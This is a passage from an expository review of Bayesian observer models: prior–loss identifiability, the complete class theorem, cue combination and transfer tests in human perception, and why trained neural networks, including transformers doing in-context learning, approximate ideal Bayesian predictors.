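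If the loss is unknown, this method breaks down. Changing the exponent from 2 to p multiplies the last term of the bias equation by (p + 2)/4, and a change in the prior can cancel the effect exactly. At a single, small noise level, an observer with prior p₁(θ) and exponent p₁ is indistinguishable from one with exponent p₂ and the prior

p₂(θ) ∝ p₁(θ) · J(θ)^((p₂ − p₁)/4).

For an observer that reports the most probable value, the exponent in this formula is −1 instead of 0.

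Suppose an observer has a uniform prior over tilts and minimizes squared error, and J is four times as high for vertical bars as for diagonal ones. An analyst who correctly assumes squared error will recover the uniform prior. One who assumes p = 8 will conclude that the observer thinks vertical bars are eight times as probable as diagonal ones, since 4^(6/4) = 8. One who assumes the observer reports the most probable value will conclude that the observer thinks vertical bars are about a third as probable as diagonal ones. All three models fit equally well. An analyst who assumes the wrong loss will recover the correct prior only if J is the same for every stimulus, because the extra factor is then constant.

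### How several noise levels help

Hahn and colleagues prove that two different levels of small noise are enough to identify the encoding, the prior and the exponent in almost all cases. The experimenter doesn't need to know either noise level. They could vary the noise by showing the stimulus for different lengths of time. Symmetric motor noise and occasional guesses do not change the result.

The trade-off formula holds at any small noise level, so the extra information must come from effects that the bias equation leaves out. These effects are smaller and grow with noise at a different rate. A slight adjustment to the prior can largely hide them at one noise level, but the same prior usually can't hide the different discrepancies at two levels. In simulations with up to 40,000 trials, going from one noise level to four often helped identify the loss more than doubling the number of trials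 did.

"Almost all" has a technical meaning here. Hahn and colleagues show that a prior and an encoding drawn independently at random from a wide range of smooth functions have zero probability of being an unidentifiable pair. But real observers may not resemble random draws, especially if their encoding has adapted to the same environment as their prior.

One important exception occurs in models of how people judge durations and other magnitudes. These models often assume that sensory noise grows in proportion to the magnitude, a pattern known as Weber's law, and that the logarithm of the magnitude has a normal prior. On the logarithmic scale, the posterior is then normal too. If w is the weight on the measurement, as before, and μ and σ₀² are the mean and variance of the prior on that scale, the estimates are

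- posterior median: exp[w log x + (1 − w) μ]
- posterior mean: exp[w log x + (1 − w)(μ + σ₀²/2)]

The noise level affects w but not σ₀²/2. So an observer that reports the posterior mean gives exactly the same answers at every noise level as one that reports the posterior median and has a prior centred σ₀²/2 higher. Straub and colleagues used this kind of prior and noise in their two-level simulation but considered only losses based on squared error. Hahn and colleagues point out that two noise levels would not have identified the exponent.

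### Tests on human data

Hahn and colleagues tested their predictions on an experiment by de Gardelle and colleagues, in which people reproduced the tilt of a striped pattern after seeing it for 20 to 1,000 milliseconds. The recovered encoding had nearly the same shape at all five durations. It was more precise for horizontal and vertical patterns, which agrees with separate measurements of the smallest tilts people can detect.

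The loss was harder to recover. With 2,000 trials at a single duration, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents usually differed by less than 5. When 2,000 trials were split between two durations with very different noise, the gap could exceed 20. All 9,936 trials together favoured a roughly uniform prior and a large exponent, such as 8. If that is right, an analyst who used only one duration and made the common assumption of squared error would have wrongly concluded, from the trade-off formula, that people expect diagonal patterns more than vertical ones.

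The second dataset, from Remington and colleagues, came from an interval-timing task with one noise level. Noise that followed Weber's law and a prior with a single peak explained the responses well, but every exponent fitted equally well. Adding three more noise levels in a simulation did not help distinguish the exponents, as the theory predicts. Giving the simulated observers a prior with two peaks did. Experimenters might be able to induce such a prior in people by first showing them mostly short and long intervals.

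The proofs cover a single continuous quantity, small noise, and symmetric losses. They also assume that the encoding keeps the same shape when the noise changes, although simulations suggest that the method still works under some departures from this assumption. Hahn and colleagues leave asymmetric losses, such as the bean-bag thrower's dislike of overshooting, to future work. Applying the results to a deterministic network would also take further work, because the network has no internal noise to vary. An experimenter can add noise to the network's inputs instead, but Hahn and colleagues found that stimulus noise is generally less informative than observer noise, and they studied stimulus noise only in observers that had both.

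### Which behaviour counts as Bayesian?

All of these methods assume that the observer is Bayesian. This assumption is hard to test by checking whether any prior and loss fit the behaviour, because the statistician Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* implies that such a check excludes very little.

A response rule's *risk* is its average loss in a given state of the world. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. The theorem is that when there are finitely many states and all losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

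The listener from the first section has a meter that reads high on 60% of trials with a tone and 20% of trials without one. We assume the listener loses one point for either type of error. Without randomizing, the listener can follow one of four rules.

| Rule | Risk with a tone | Risk without a tone | Prior probability of a tone that makes it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no tone" | 1 | 0 | 25% or less |
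| Answer "tone" if the meter reads high | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% to 67% |
| Always answer "tone" | 0 | 1 | 67% or more |
| Answer "tone" if the meter reads low | 0.6 | 0.8 | none |

Three of the four rules are Bayes-optimal for some prior, including the two that ignore the meter. The theorem excludes only the fourth, which uses the meter backwards. Even that rule would be Bayes-optimal if the analyst allowed for a listener who mistakenly believes that tones make the meter read low.

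With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) reviews several versions. Roughly, the sets of states and responses must be compact, which excludes quantities that can grow without limit, and small changes in the state must make only small changes to the loss and the risk. Without such conditions, an admissible rule may be only a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

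For example, suppose an observer must estimate a quantity that could be any number from one measurement x, which has normal noise of variance 1, and the loss is squared error. Reporting x is admissible, but no prior makes it optimal. A normal prior with mean 0 and variance K gives the estimate Kx/(K + 1), which approaches x as K grows but never reaches it. Every admissible rule is such a limit only under certain conditions, for instance on the shape of the loss function. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, remove most of these conditions by extending the number system. They show that a rule is admissible exactly when it is at least as good as every ordinary rule under a prior that gives every state some positive weight, which may be infinitely small.

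The theorem takes the loss as given, so an analyst who can also choose the loss has even more freedom. In the extreme case, a loss function that assigned the same penalty to every response would make any behaviour optimal. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, conclude that the problem of inferring beliefs and losses from behaviour always has more than one solution. They therefore restrict the possible models in advance and compare how well each explains the data. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* uses the same freedom to replace cost functions with prior beliefs that produce the same behaviour.

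In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) use the theorem to argue that any neural network that minimizes a cost function can be viewed as performing approximate Bayesian inference under some prior. Because this description fits every such network, it cannot explain how one differs from another. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not specify the form of the network's supposed model of the world. Their work is more informative where it shows how the parts of one class of networks correspond to the terms of a Bayesian model.

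### What a good fit leaves open

Hahn and colleagues say that their results apply only if the data are consistent with a Bayesian observer. They recommend simulating responses from the fitted model and checking that these reproduce the biases and variability in the real data. This check can expose a bad model, but it can't expose a system that gives Bayesian answers without using Bayes' rule, such as the table of coin-toss predictions.

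A machine that halves a noisy sensor reading and adds 10 can behave exactly like a Bayesian observer. If the noise is normal with variance 4 and the analyst assumes squared error, the matching observer has a normal prior with mean 20 and variance 4. With enough data, the analyst can estimate this prior precisely, although the machine stores no prior and computes no posterior.

Varying the noise would distinguish this machine from the Bayesian observer. If the noise variance rose to 12, the observer would divide the reading by 4 and add 15, while the machine would keep halving it and adding 10. But an engineer could give the machine a second setting for noisier readings, and its answers would then match the observer's again.

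Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, warn that when a Bayesian model fits behaviour well, researchers are tempted to conclude that people explicitly use Bayes' rule. They suggest testing people with every combination of four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast, so that rival models are more likely to make different predictions. Such an experiment could rule out many simple alternatives, but not a machine with the right setting for each of the 64 conditions. Fitting a Bayesian model to that machine's behaviour would still yield a prior, a noise level and a loss function.

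## Does near-optimal behaviour show that an observer uses Bayes' rule?

An experimenter who calculates the ideal observer's behaviour in advance makes a riskier prediction than one who fits a Bayesian model to finished data. The best-known predictions of this kind concern *cue combination*, in which a person estimates one quantity from two sources of information, such as the height of a block from sight and touch. The experimenter measures how noisy each sense is alone, then calculates how an ideal observer would combine them. People often come close to the predicted behaviour, but psychologists still disagree about whether this shows that people use Bayes' rule.

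### Combining sight and touch

Suppose that touch gives a measurement x₁ of the block's height and sight gives a measurement x₂. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ₁² and σ₂², and all heights are equally probable beforehand. The ideal observer's estimate is then the weighted average w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where

w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and w₂ = 1 − w₁. Each cue counts in proportion to its *reliability*, the reciprocal of its variance. The combined estimate has the variance

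σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

which is lower than that of either cue alone.

If the standard deviation is 2 mm for touch and 1 mm for sight, their reliabilities are 0.25 and 1, so touch gets a weight of 0.2 and sight gets 0.8. For a block that feels 51 mm tall and looks 56 mm tall, the estimate is 55 mm. The standard deviation of such estimates is 0.89 mm, a little lower than for sight alone.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested both predictions in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002). People judged the height of a simulated ridge that they saw and felt between finger and thumb. Ernst and Banks first measured the smallest height difference each person could detect by touch alone, and by sight alone at four levels of visual noise. These measurements determined the predicted weights. Measuring each sense alone first is now standard practice,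 according to *Multisensory Oddity Detection as Bayesian Inference*, because it leaves the modeller no noise levels to adjust afterwards.

People then used both senses together, and on some trials the ridge looked slightly taller or shorter than it felt. Ernst and Banks measured how tall an ordinary ridge had to be to seem equal to the conflicting one. In the example above, a match at 55 mm would mean a weight of 0.8 for sight. When the picture was clear, people's judgements mostly followed sight, and as the noise increased they shifted towards touch by about the amount the formula predicts. People's ability to detect height differences using both senses was also close to the prediction.

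Later experiments with other pairs of cues found the same bias towards the more reliable cue. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (Stengård and van den Berg, 2019) lists examples, including sight and hearing for judging an object's location, and two visual cues for judging its depth or slant.

The formula assumes that both cues come from the same object, so the conflicts in such experiments must be small. When a sound and an image are far apart, an ideal observer should allow for separate sources. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* compared models of where people locate sights and sounds. A model that infers whether a sight and a sound have a common cause explained the responses much better than one that always merges them.

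The weights are a more demanding test than the precision of the combined estimate. In the example, any weight for touch between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a standard deviation within 3.2% of the ideal, and someone who ignored touch would be only 12% worse than the ideal observer. Researchers who measured only precision might therefore report near-optimal cue combination in a person who did not combine the cues.

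### Getting the right weights by trial and error

Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-optimal performance is a necessary but weak test of the claim that people use Bayesian inference. They support this with a model that combines cues almost optimally by a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe the model as a reinforcement learner, which adjusts its responses according to how well earlier ones turned out. It learns a separate look-up table for each combination of prior and sensory noise, without learning any of the probability distributions.

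A stripped-down version shows why this works. A learner starts with any weight w for touch and 1 − w for sight, and after each trial learns the block's true height. It then changes w slightly in the direction that would have reduced its error. With the noise levels above, the average squared error is

4w² + (1 − w)²,

which is lowest at w = 0.2. With small enough adjustments, the learner settles close to the ideal weight and achieves a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm. It never estimates how noisy either sense is. If the experimenter uses four levels of visual noise, the learner can store four weights, one for each level.

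People, who have had years of experience seeing and touching the same objects, could plausibly behave near-optimally without using Bayes' rule. Other species could too. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, cite a 1981 paper by Anthony Janetos and Blaine Cole on two tasks in which animals performed almost as well as an optimal algorithm. In both tasks, a very simple behavioural rule would have done nearly as well.

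### Transfer tests

Maloney and Mamassian propose changing one part of the task and observing how the person responds before they have had time to learn. A Bayesian observer stores the prior, the likelihood and the loss function separately, so it can combine a familiar prior with a new loss function, or a familiar loss function with a new level of noise. A learner that has stored only which response to give to each stimulus has to start learning again.

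Suppose the picture of the block becomes blurry and the standard deviation of sight rises from 1 mm to 2 mm, so that both senses are equally reliable. An observer who notices the blur and applies the formula will immediately give each sense a weight of 0.5, for a standard deviation of 1.41 mm. The trial-and-error learner will at first keep its old weights, which now give a standard deviation of 1.65 mm, and will improve only with feedback. The two observers are indistinguishable before the change and again after enough practice, so the informative trials are the first few after the change.

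Maloney and Zhang describe experiments on rapid pointing by Julia Trommershäuser and colleagues that meet this standard. People had 700 milliseconds to touch a green circle on a screen. After several hundred practice trials, a red circle that carried a penalty appeared, partly overlapping the green one. Because fast movements are inaccurate, the best strategy was to aim away from the red circle, by a distance that depended on the person's accuracy and the position of the circles. People aimed close to the best point in each of six arrangements. Their aim showed no trend over the early trials, although there would have been one if they had learned from the penalties.

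In a related experiment, Todd Hudson and colleagues rewarded or penalized people according to how long their reach took, and compared their behaviour with a simulated learner. After a penalty or a miss, the learner moved its intended time a step in the appropriate direction. It ended up with roughly the same average times as people, so the averages alone would not have ruled it out as an account of how people learned. But its successive reach times were correlated, and in 17 of 20 cases they varied more than they had during practice. People's reach times showed neither pattern.

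People do not always adjust well when the rewards change. When they had to touch two targets in a row within a time limit, they spent slightly more time on the first even when the second was worth five times as much. People can also transfer what they have learned to new conditions without behaving optimally. Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert shifted a cursor sideways from people's hidden hands and briefly showed its position as a cloud of dots. When the cloud was wide, people never saw where their movement ended, so they could not learn from their errors. They still relied less on the dots when the cloud was wider. But the noise levels that best explained their behaviour were 0.67 and 0.8 cm, whereas Maloney and Zhang give the actual values as 1 and 2 cm.

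Maloney and Zhang call a system that follows the Bayesian calculation with incorrect priors, likelihoods or rewards an imperfectly optimal observer. They propose a *comparison test* for such a system, in which the experimenter estimates a person's prior for the same quantity in two different tasks. If the estimates disagree, the person probably doesn't use a single stored prior for both tasks, however well a Bayesian model fits their behaviour in each task.

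Passing a transfer test rules out the learner with a separate table for each condition. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that takes the noise level as an input, such as a rule that gives a cloud of dots less weight the wider it is. A person could have learned such a rule outside the laboratory. A transfer test rules out more shortcuts when the experimenter changes more parts of the task and when the new conditions are less like familiar ones.

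### Switching between tasks with the same best policy

In *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, Sohn and Jazayeri (2021) based a test on the ambiguity between priors and loss functions. They call two different prior–cost pairs *metamers* if both have the same optimal policy, and they examined how people respond to a switch from one pair to the other.

The two listeners from the previous section, who always agree, help show why the switch is informative. A single listener now starts with a task where sound A is four times as probable as sound B and both errors carry the same penalty. Without warning, the sounds become equally common, and missing an A is penalised four times as heavily as missing a B. The best policy before and after the switch is to answer "A" whenever the data are more than a quarter as probable under A as under B.

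A listener who learned this policy by trial and error has no reason to change it, because it still earns the best possible score. But one who keeps separate estimates of the probabilities and costs has to revise both, and may revise one sooner than the other.

| Listener's beliefs | Probability of A relative to B | Cost of missing A relative to B | Answers "A" when the data are at least this probable under A, relative to B |
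|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Only the probabilities revised | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the costs revised | 4 | 4 | 1/16 |
| Both revised | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |

The listener with separate estimates may therefore perform worse for a while and then recover. This temporary departure from the best policy is evidence for the Bayesian account, although such departures usually count against it. The absence of a departure is less conclusive, because if the listener revised both estimates at matching rates, for example by passing through a ratio of 2 for each, the errors would cancel and the policy would never change.

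Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to interval timing and to visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the hand and people must adjust their aim. The results supported a Bayesian learning strategy in interval timing but not in visuomotor rotation. Bayesian models had traditionally explained behaviour in both tasks, so their success could not have revealed this difference.

### When transfer depends on instructions

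Most transfer tests use simple tasks. In one, Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Körding (2014) trained people to find a target with either precise or imprecise sensory information. They changed how widely the target's position varied, then let people practise with only one of the two kinds of information. When the other kind returned, without feedback, people immediately gave it a different weight than before. They had combined a newly learned prior with a familiar level of noise.

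Kiryakova and colleagues tried a harder version of the task. People estimated the horizontal position of a hidden octopus from eight dots scattered around it. A white octopus appeared on one side of the screen and a black one on the other. One colour stayed close to its usual position and the other ranged more widely, so people had two priors to learn. The dots had a low or medium spread during the first three blocks of 300 trials, and a high spread first appeared in the fourth block.

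The ideal observer uses the cue-combination formula here too, with the prior in place of the second cue. The wide-ranging octopus's positions had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the screen's width. The dots had a standard deviation of 3% at the medium spread and 6% at the high spread, and averaging eight dots divides the variance by eight. The ideal weight on the dots is therefore 0.85 for the medium spread and 0.58 for the high one.

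Among 26 participants, the weight on the dots was not significantly lower for the high spread than for the medium one. When people guessed an octopus's position without any dots, their guesses had almost the right average and spread, so a failure to learn the priors does not explain this result. But the result does not favour a look-up table either, since the weight on the new dots did not fall with practice over the last two blocks, even with feedback on every trial.

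Kiryakova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 12 new participants and one extra hint, that one octopus tended to stay in a particular area while the other moved around a lot. This time people gave the widely spread dots significantly less weight than the medium ones, and did so without further practice. A direct comparison of the two experiments confirmed that the hint made a difference.

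Even with the hint, people relied on the dots with medium and wide spreads much more than the ideal observer would. They also did so in a third experiment that included all three spreads from the start, so the difficulty was not limited to transfer. Kiryakova and colleagues found that much of the discrepancy fitted a model in which people weight the dots only according to their own internal noise in using them. People may have treated the average of the dots as more trustworthy than it was. The second experiment was small, but it suggests that people's understanding of the task can affect whether they transfer what they know.

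### The dispute over optimality

Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011) that many Bayesian accounts of the mind have too few constraints, because modellers neither measure the environment the prior is supposed to come from nor use evidence about mental processes. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) added that modellers can choose priors, likelihoods and loss functions after seeing the data, and that they rarely test their models against non-Bayesian alternatives.

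Tom Griffiths, Nick Chater and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs (and what those beliefs actually are)* (2012). As Xue and Rahnev summarize it, they argue that Bayesian inference is best understood as a framework for explaining why cognition is the way it is. In Marr's terms, it describes the function without specifying the algorithm. This is a reasonable defence of Bayesian models, but on this view a good match doesn't show that an observer uses Bayes' rule. It also doesn't answer the complaint about flexible assumptions, because a prior chosen to fit the data explains no more about a function than about an algorithm.

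Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, challenged the claim that people are nearly optimal. They reviewed departures from the ideal in eight areas, including the weighting of cues, the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and people's confidence in their answers. In one case they reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. Each person completed four sessions of 480 trials. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person gave one answer significantly more often than the other, and these preferences were fairly stable from day to day.

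In tasks like this, the average criterion for a whole group is usually close to optimal, but the average can hide large individual biases that cancel out. Suppose two people both have a d′ of 2, and one answers "clockwise" on 70% of trials and the other on 30%. Their average is 50%, the same as an unbiased person's, but each is right on only about 77% of trials, compared with 84% for an unbiased person with the same d′.

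The same artefact can look like cue combination. If one person in five relies only on touch and the rest rely only on sight, the group's average weights are 0.2 for touch and 0.8 for sight, which match the ideal values in the block example even though nobody has combined the two cues. A single person who relied on touch on a random fifth of trials, and on sight otherwise, would also have an average touch weight of 0.2, but their estimates would have a standard deviation of about 1.26 mm instead of the ideal 0.89 mm. Measuring each person's precision as well as their weights would reveal both cases.

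The figure of 57 sessions does not show how much the biases mattered. With 480 trials, giving one answer 55% of the time is enough for statistical significance, but a bias of that size lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point for a person with a d′ of 2. Rahnev and Denison also acknowledge that an optimal observer could appear biased if the two tilts produced unequal amounts of internal noise. Their reanalysis is good evidence against exact optimality in individuals, but weaker evidence against near-optimality.

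Other experiments have found larger losses. Most studies of perceptual decisions offer people only two options. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) reports four experiments that offered more, and concludes that most of the information in the sensory representation does not reach the decision stage.

Rahnev and Denison recommend building detailed models of observers that explain behaviour across many tasks. They want researchers to drop the question of optimality, rather than replace the label "optimal" with "suboptimal". In *Credo for optimality*, a commentary published with their article, Stocker partly answers Maloney and Zhang's concern about fitting models after the fact. Stocker argues that assuming optimality yields a numerical prediction for a new task before anyone has collected data, and sees no rival principle that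 can do this as generally.

Stocker also distinguishes an ideal observer, which is limited only by the information it receives, from an optimal observer, which also has internal limits and does the best it can within them. People who fall short of the ideal may still be optimal. For example, judgements of tilt are often biased away from the most common orientations, whereas a traditional Bayesian model predicts a bias towards them. Xue-Xin Wei and Stocker explained the discrepancy by assuming that the brain has limited resources for encoding stimuli and uses them efficiently, so it encodes common orientations more precisely.

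An added constraint like this could be an excuse for a failed prediction. What counts in its favour is that it led to a new one. Under Wei and Stocker's assumption, the prior p(θ) is proportional to √J(θ), where J is the precision of the encoding. The equation for a squared-error observer's bias in the previous section then reduces to

bias(θ) = ½ (1 / J(θ))′.

The prior no longer appears in the expression for the bias. Since 1/J is proportional to the square of the smallest difference a person can detect, experimenters can measure how this threshold varies and use that to predict the shape of the bias. Measuring the bias could then show that the prediction is wrong. Stocker's broader expectation, that an optimal model can eventually accommodate most known shortfalls, is much harder to test because a modeller can always look for another constraint.

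The dispute conflates whether people perform optimally with whether they use Bayes' rule. Performance alone does not settle the second question, because an observer can fall short by applying the rule to incorrect beliefs, and a trial-and-error learner can score almost perfectly without using it. The critics are right that perception is not optimal in general and that many Bayesian models have been too flexible. The criticism about flexibility is much weaker against cue-combination experiments that measure each sense's noise beforehand.

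### Comparing Bayesian models with their rivals

Stengård and van den Berg designed an experiment to address several of these criticisms. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and reported whether one of them was a target. Targets generally tilted clockwise and distractors generally tilted counterclockwise. Some ellipses were long and thin, which made their tilt easy to judge, and others were rounder. The display lasted either 67 milliseconds or until the person responded.

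Before the search task, each person judged the tilt of single ellipses, which gave a separate estimate of their sensory noise. Without this estimate, an analyst can mistake the effects of poor decisions for sensory noise. For example, an observer whose d′ is 18% below the ideal looks optimal if the analyst raises the assumed noise by about 22%. Stengård and van den Berg used the estimates to limit the noise levels in their Bayesian models for the brief displays. They left the parameters of the non-Bayesian models unconstrained, so any advantage in flexibility went to those models.

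If targets tilt by μ on average and distractors by −μ, the evidence from an ellipse with a measured tilt of x is

exp[2μx / (σ² + σₑ²)],

where σ² is the variance of the sensory noise and σₑ² is the variance of the tilts themselves. The ideal observer averages this quantity over the four ellipses and answers "present" if the result exceeds 1. The most successful rival was the "max" rule, which answers "present" if the largest measured tilt exceeds a fixed criterion.

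When all the ellipses are equally easy to judge, these rules nearly always agree. Suppose μ is 5 degrees, the tilts do not vary and σ is 5 degrees. If one ellipse measures 8 degrees and the other three measure −5, the evidence is 24.5 from the first and 0.14 from each of the others. The average is 6.2, almost all of it from the largest tilt, so the ideal observer answers "present". But if the first ellipse is rounder, with a σ of 8 degrees, its evidence falls to 3.5 and the average to 0.97. The ideal observer then answers "absent", while the max rule gives the same answer as before.

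Averaged over all conditions, people's d′ was 18.1% below the ideal, an efficiency of about 0.67. Stengård and van den Berg compared 14 models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. For the brief displays, which mixed long and round ellipses, the best model was an "imperfect Bayesian" that adds random error and a constant bias to the ideal calculation. It beat every other model by an average of at least 19.6 points, and a gap of 10 counts as decisive. When people had unlimited time, all the ellipses were equally elongated, and a version of the max rule with random error came out 4.4 points ahead of the imperfect Bayesian. That order reversed when both models had the same limits on how often people guess.

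This is strong evidence that people take the reliability of each ellipse into account. It is weaker evidence that they calculate probabilities, because none of the ten non-Bayesian models adjusted for reliability. A max rule that discounted rounder ellipses might have done better. The random error in the winning model also covers many faults, including incorrect beliefs about the task and noise in the calculation, and the experiment could not separate them.

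Shan Shen and Wei Ji Ma (2016) reached a similar conclusion using another visual task, which they chose because its optimal rule is complicated and no simple rule comes close to it. None of the simple rules they tested described people's answers well. The optimal rule did, but several complicated suboptimal rules fitted equally well, so the experiment could not single out Bayes' rule.

### Rules for a stronger test

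Researchers should fix the ideal observer before the test. In cue combination, this means measuring the noise of each cue separately and deriving the weights from those measurements alone. This is often easier with a trained network, because the researcher has chosen the training data and the loss function and can calculate the ideal predictions from them. Researchers have also given cue-combination tests to language models, but the noise and the prior are much harder to know there.

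The experimenter should also analyse individuals, or separately trained copies of a network, one by one before averaging their predictions. The average over many copies could come close to a posterior predictive even if each copy based its predictions on a single hypothesis.

Finally, a study should compare the Bayesian model with other models, in conditions where their predictions differ. *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals* notes that some earlier studies had concluded that people combine emotional cues optimally without testing any competing model. It therefore added several, including one that gives a person's face and body the same weight as the surrounding scene. Equal weighting performs almost as well as the ideal when the cues are similarly reliable. If the cues have standard deviations of 1.2 and 1, the standard deviation of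 the combined estimate is less than 2% above the ideal. The gap grows to 25% if they are 2 and 1, and equal weighting is then worse than using the better cue alone.

Comparisons between Bayesian and simpler models sometimes favour the simpler ones. Xue and Rahnev point to studies of how confident people are in their perceptual decisions. A Bayesian observer's confidence is the posterior probability that its answer is correct, so it depends on both the strength and the noise of the evidence. In simpler models, people report the strength of the evidence without calculating a probability. These models have fitted people's confidence better in several comparisons, though Xue and Rahnev regard this result as preliminary.

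## Why would a trained network match an ideal observer?

Researchers who train a network to predict sequences choose both the data and the loss, so if training succeeds, the network's predictions must approach the ideal observer's, whatever steps produce them. When people combine sight and touch almost ideally, their performance needs another explanation, because nobody trained them on the experiment's noise levels and loss function.

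### The lowest possible log loss

Suppose that each training sequence comes from a task θ drawn at random from a prior, such as a coin with an unknown bias. Let c be the part of the sequence seen so far and y the next outcome. A predictor assigns a probability q(y | c) to every possible outcome and loses −log q(y | c) for the one that occurs. Among all sequences that begin with c, the next outcome has the distribution

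p(y | c) = Σ p(θ | c) p(y | θ, c), summed over θ,

which is the posterior predictive. The expected loss after c is

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + KL(p ‖ q), with both sums over y.

The first term on the right does not depend on the predictor, and the KL divergence is zero only when q equals p. A predictor can give a different answer for each c, so the one with the lowest overall loss gives the posterior predictive for every c.

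For example, suppose half the coins in a training set land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20%. Of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with a head, 400 from the first kind of coin and 100 from the second. A second head follows in 320 + 20 = 340 of them, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, because after one head the posterior probability of the first kind is 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A network can learn this number as a frequency, without representing two kinds of coin.

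Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on these two kinds of coin and another on coins with every bias equally likely. They tested both on the two kinds of coin. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The corresponding ideal observers differed by 2.290 bits.

The proof holds however the predictor works. The grid, the counter and the table from the first section all have essentially the lowest possible loss. A close match therefore partly confirms that training worked, meaning that the network's design could express the function, the data were sufficient, and the weight changes led to it.

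The proof also barely constrains the network's predictions on sequences that rarely occur in training. If a sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a prediction 5 bits worse than the ideal observer's adds only 0.000005 bits to the average loss.

### Where the idea came from

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument for networks with memory. They point out that the training data are already filtered by Bayes' rule, as in the coin example, and say the trained networks behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

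Ortega and colleagues also trained a small LSTM, a network that updates a fixed-size memory after each input, on sequences of ten coin tosses. A plot of its memory states looked much like a grid of head and tail counts, which suggests that the network runs something close to the counter. But they warn that training does not force a network to use the most economical memory, and that networks with different starting weights can end up with different systems of states. Each system could still give near-ideal predictions.

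*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like Bayes-optimal ones, and each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. Mikulik and colleagues take this as evidence that the two have a similar computational structure, a stronger claim than that they behave alike.

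*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) applies the idea to language models. It treats each document as the output of a *hidden Markov model*, a process whose hidden state changes at random from step to step and sets the probabilities of the next visible symbol. Each document has its own "concept", which determines how the hidden state changes. The paper proves that an ideal predictor of such documents will also infer the concept behind a prompt made of examples, if the concepts are distinct enough. The proof assumes that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so it doesn't show how close a real network comes to the ideal predictor.

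In their experiments, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM trained on documents from five concepts had similar losses on new documents, 1.33 and 1.35. But on prompts with 64 examples, the LSTM was right 96% of the time and the transformer only 85%. A prompt joins separate examples, which makes it improbable as a document, so the average loss on documents hardly constrains how a network responds to prompts.

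### Tasks with known posteriors

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built tasks that let them compare a network with the exact posterior at every step. In the *bijection* task, a hidden one-to-one mapping pairs 20 input symbols with 20 outputs, and the network predicts each output before seeing it. In another task, the network tracks a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Every sequence has a new mapping or a new process, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing them.

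Each hidden Markov sequence begins with an encoding of the process's probabilities, which leaves only the current state unknown. The ideal observer finds the *belief state*, the posterior over the hidden state, with a rule called the forward algorithm. If αₜ(s) is the probability of state s after the symbol oₜ, then

αₜ(s) ∝ p(oₜ | s) Σ p(s | r) αₜ₋₁(r), summed over the previous states r.

The main measure was the error in *entropy*, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. Sixteen equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 4 bits. A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average error of 0.003 bits on bijections, and another of the same size had an error of 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov models. Two predictions can have the same entropy but favour different outcomes, so Agarwal and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the ideal. It averaged 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats (a nat is about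 1.44 bits) for new inputs in the bijection task and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats for hidden Markov models.

One of the hidden Markov figures must be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also report an average total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictors give to any event) of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence must be at least twice the square of this distance, or 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats, which is larger than the reported divergence. A divergence of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ nats would still be a close match.

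Two further tasks gave similar results. In a regression task with three unknown weights, a transformer's KL divergence from the ideal observer was 0.034 nats. In a recall task, which required finding the partner of a given symbol among 16 earlier pairs, a transformer answered correctly every time.

### Crossing out outputs

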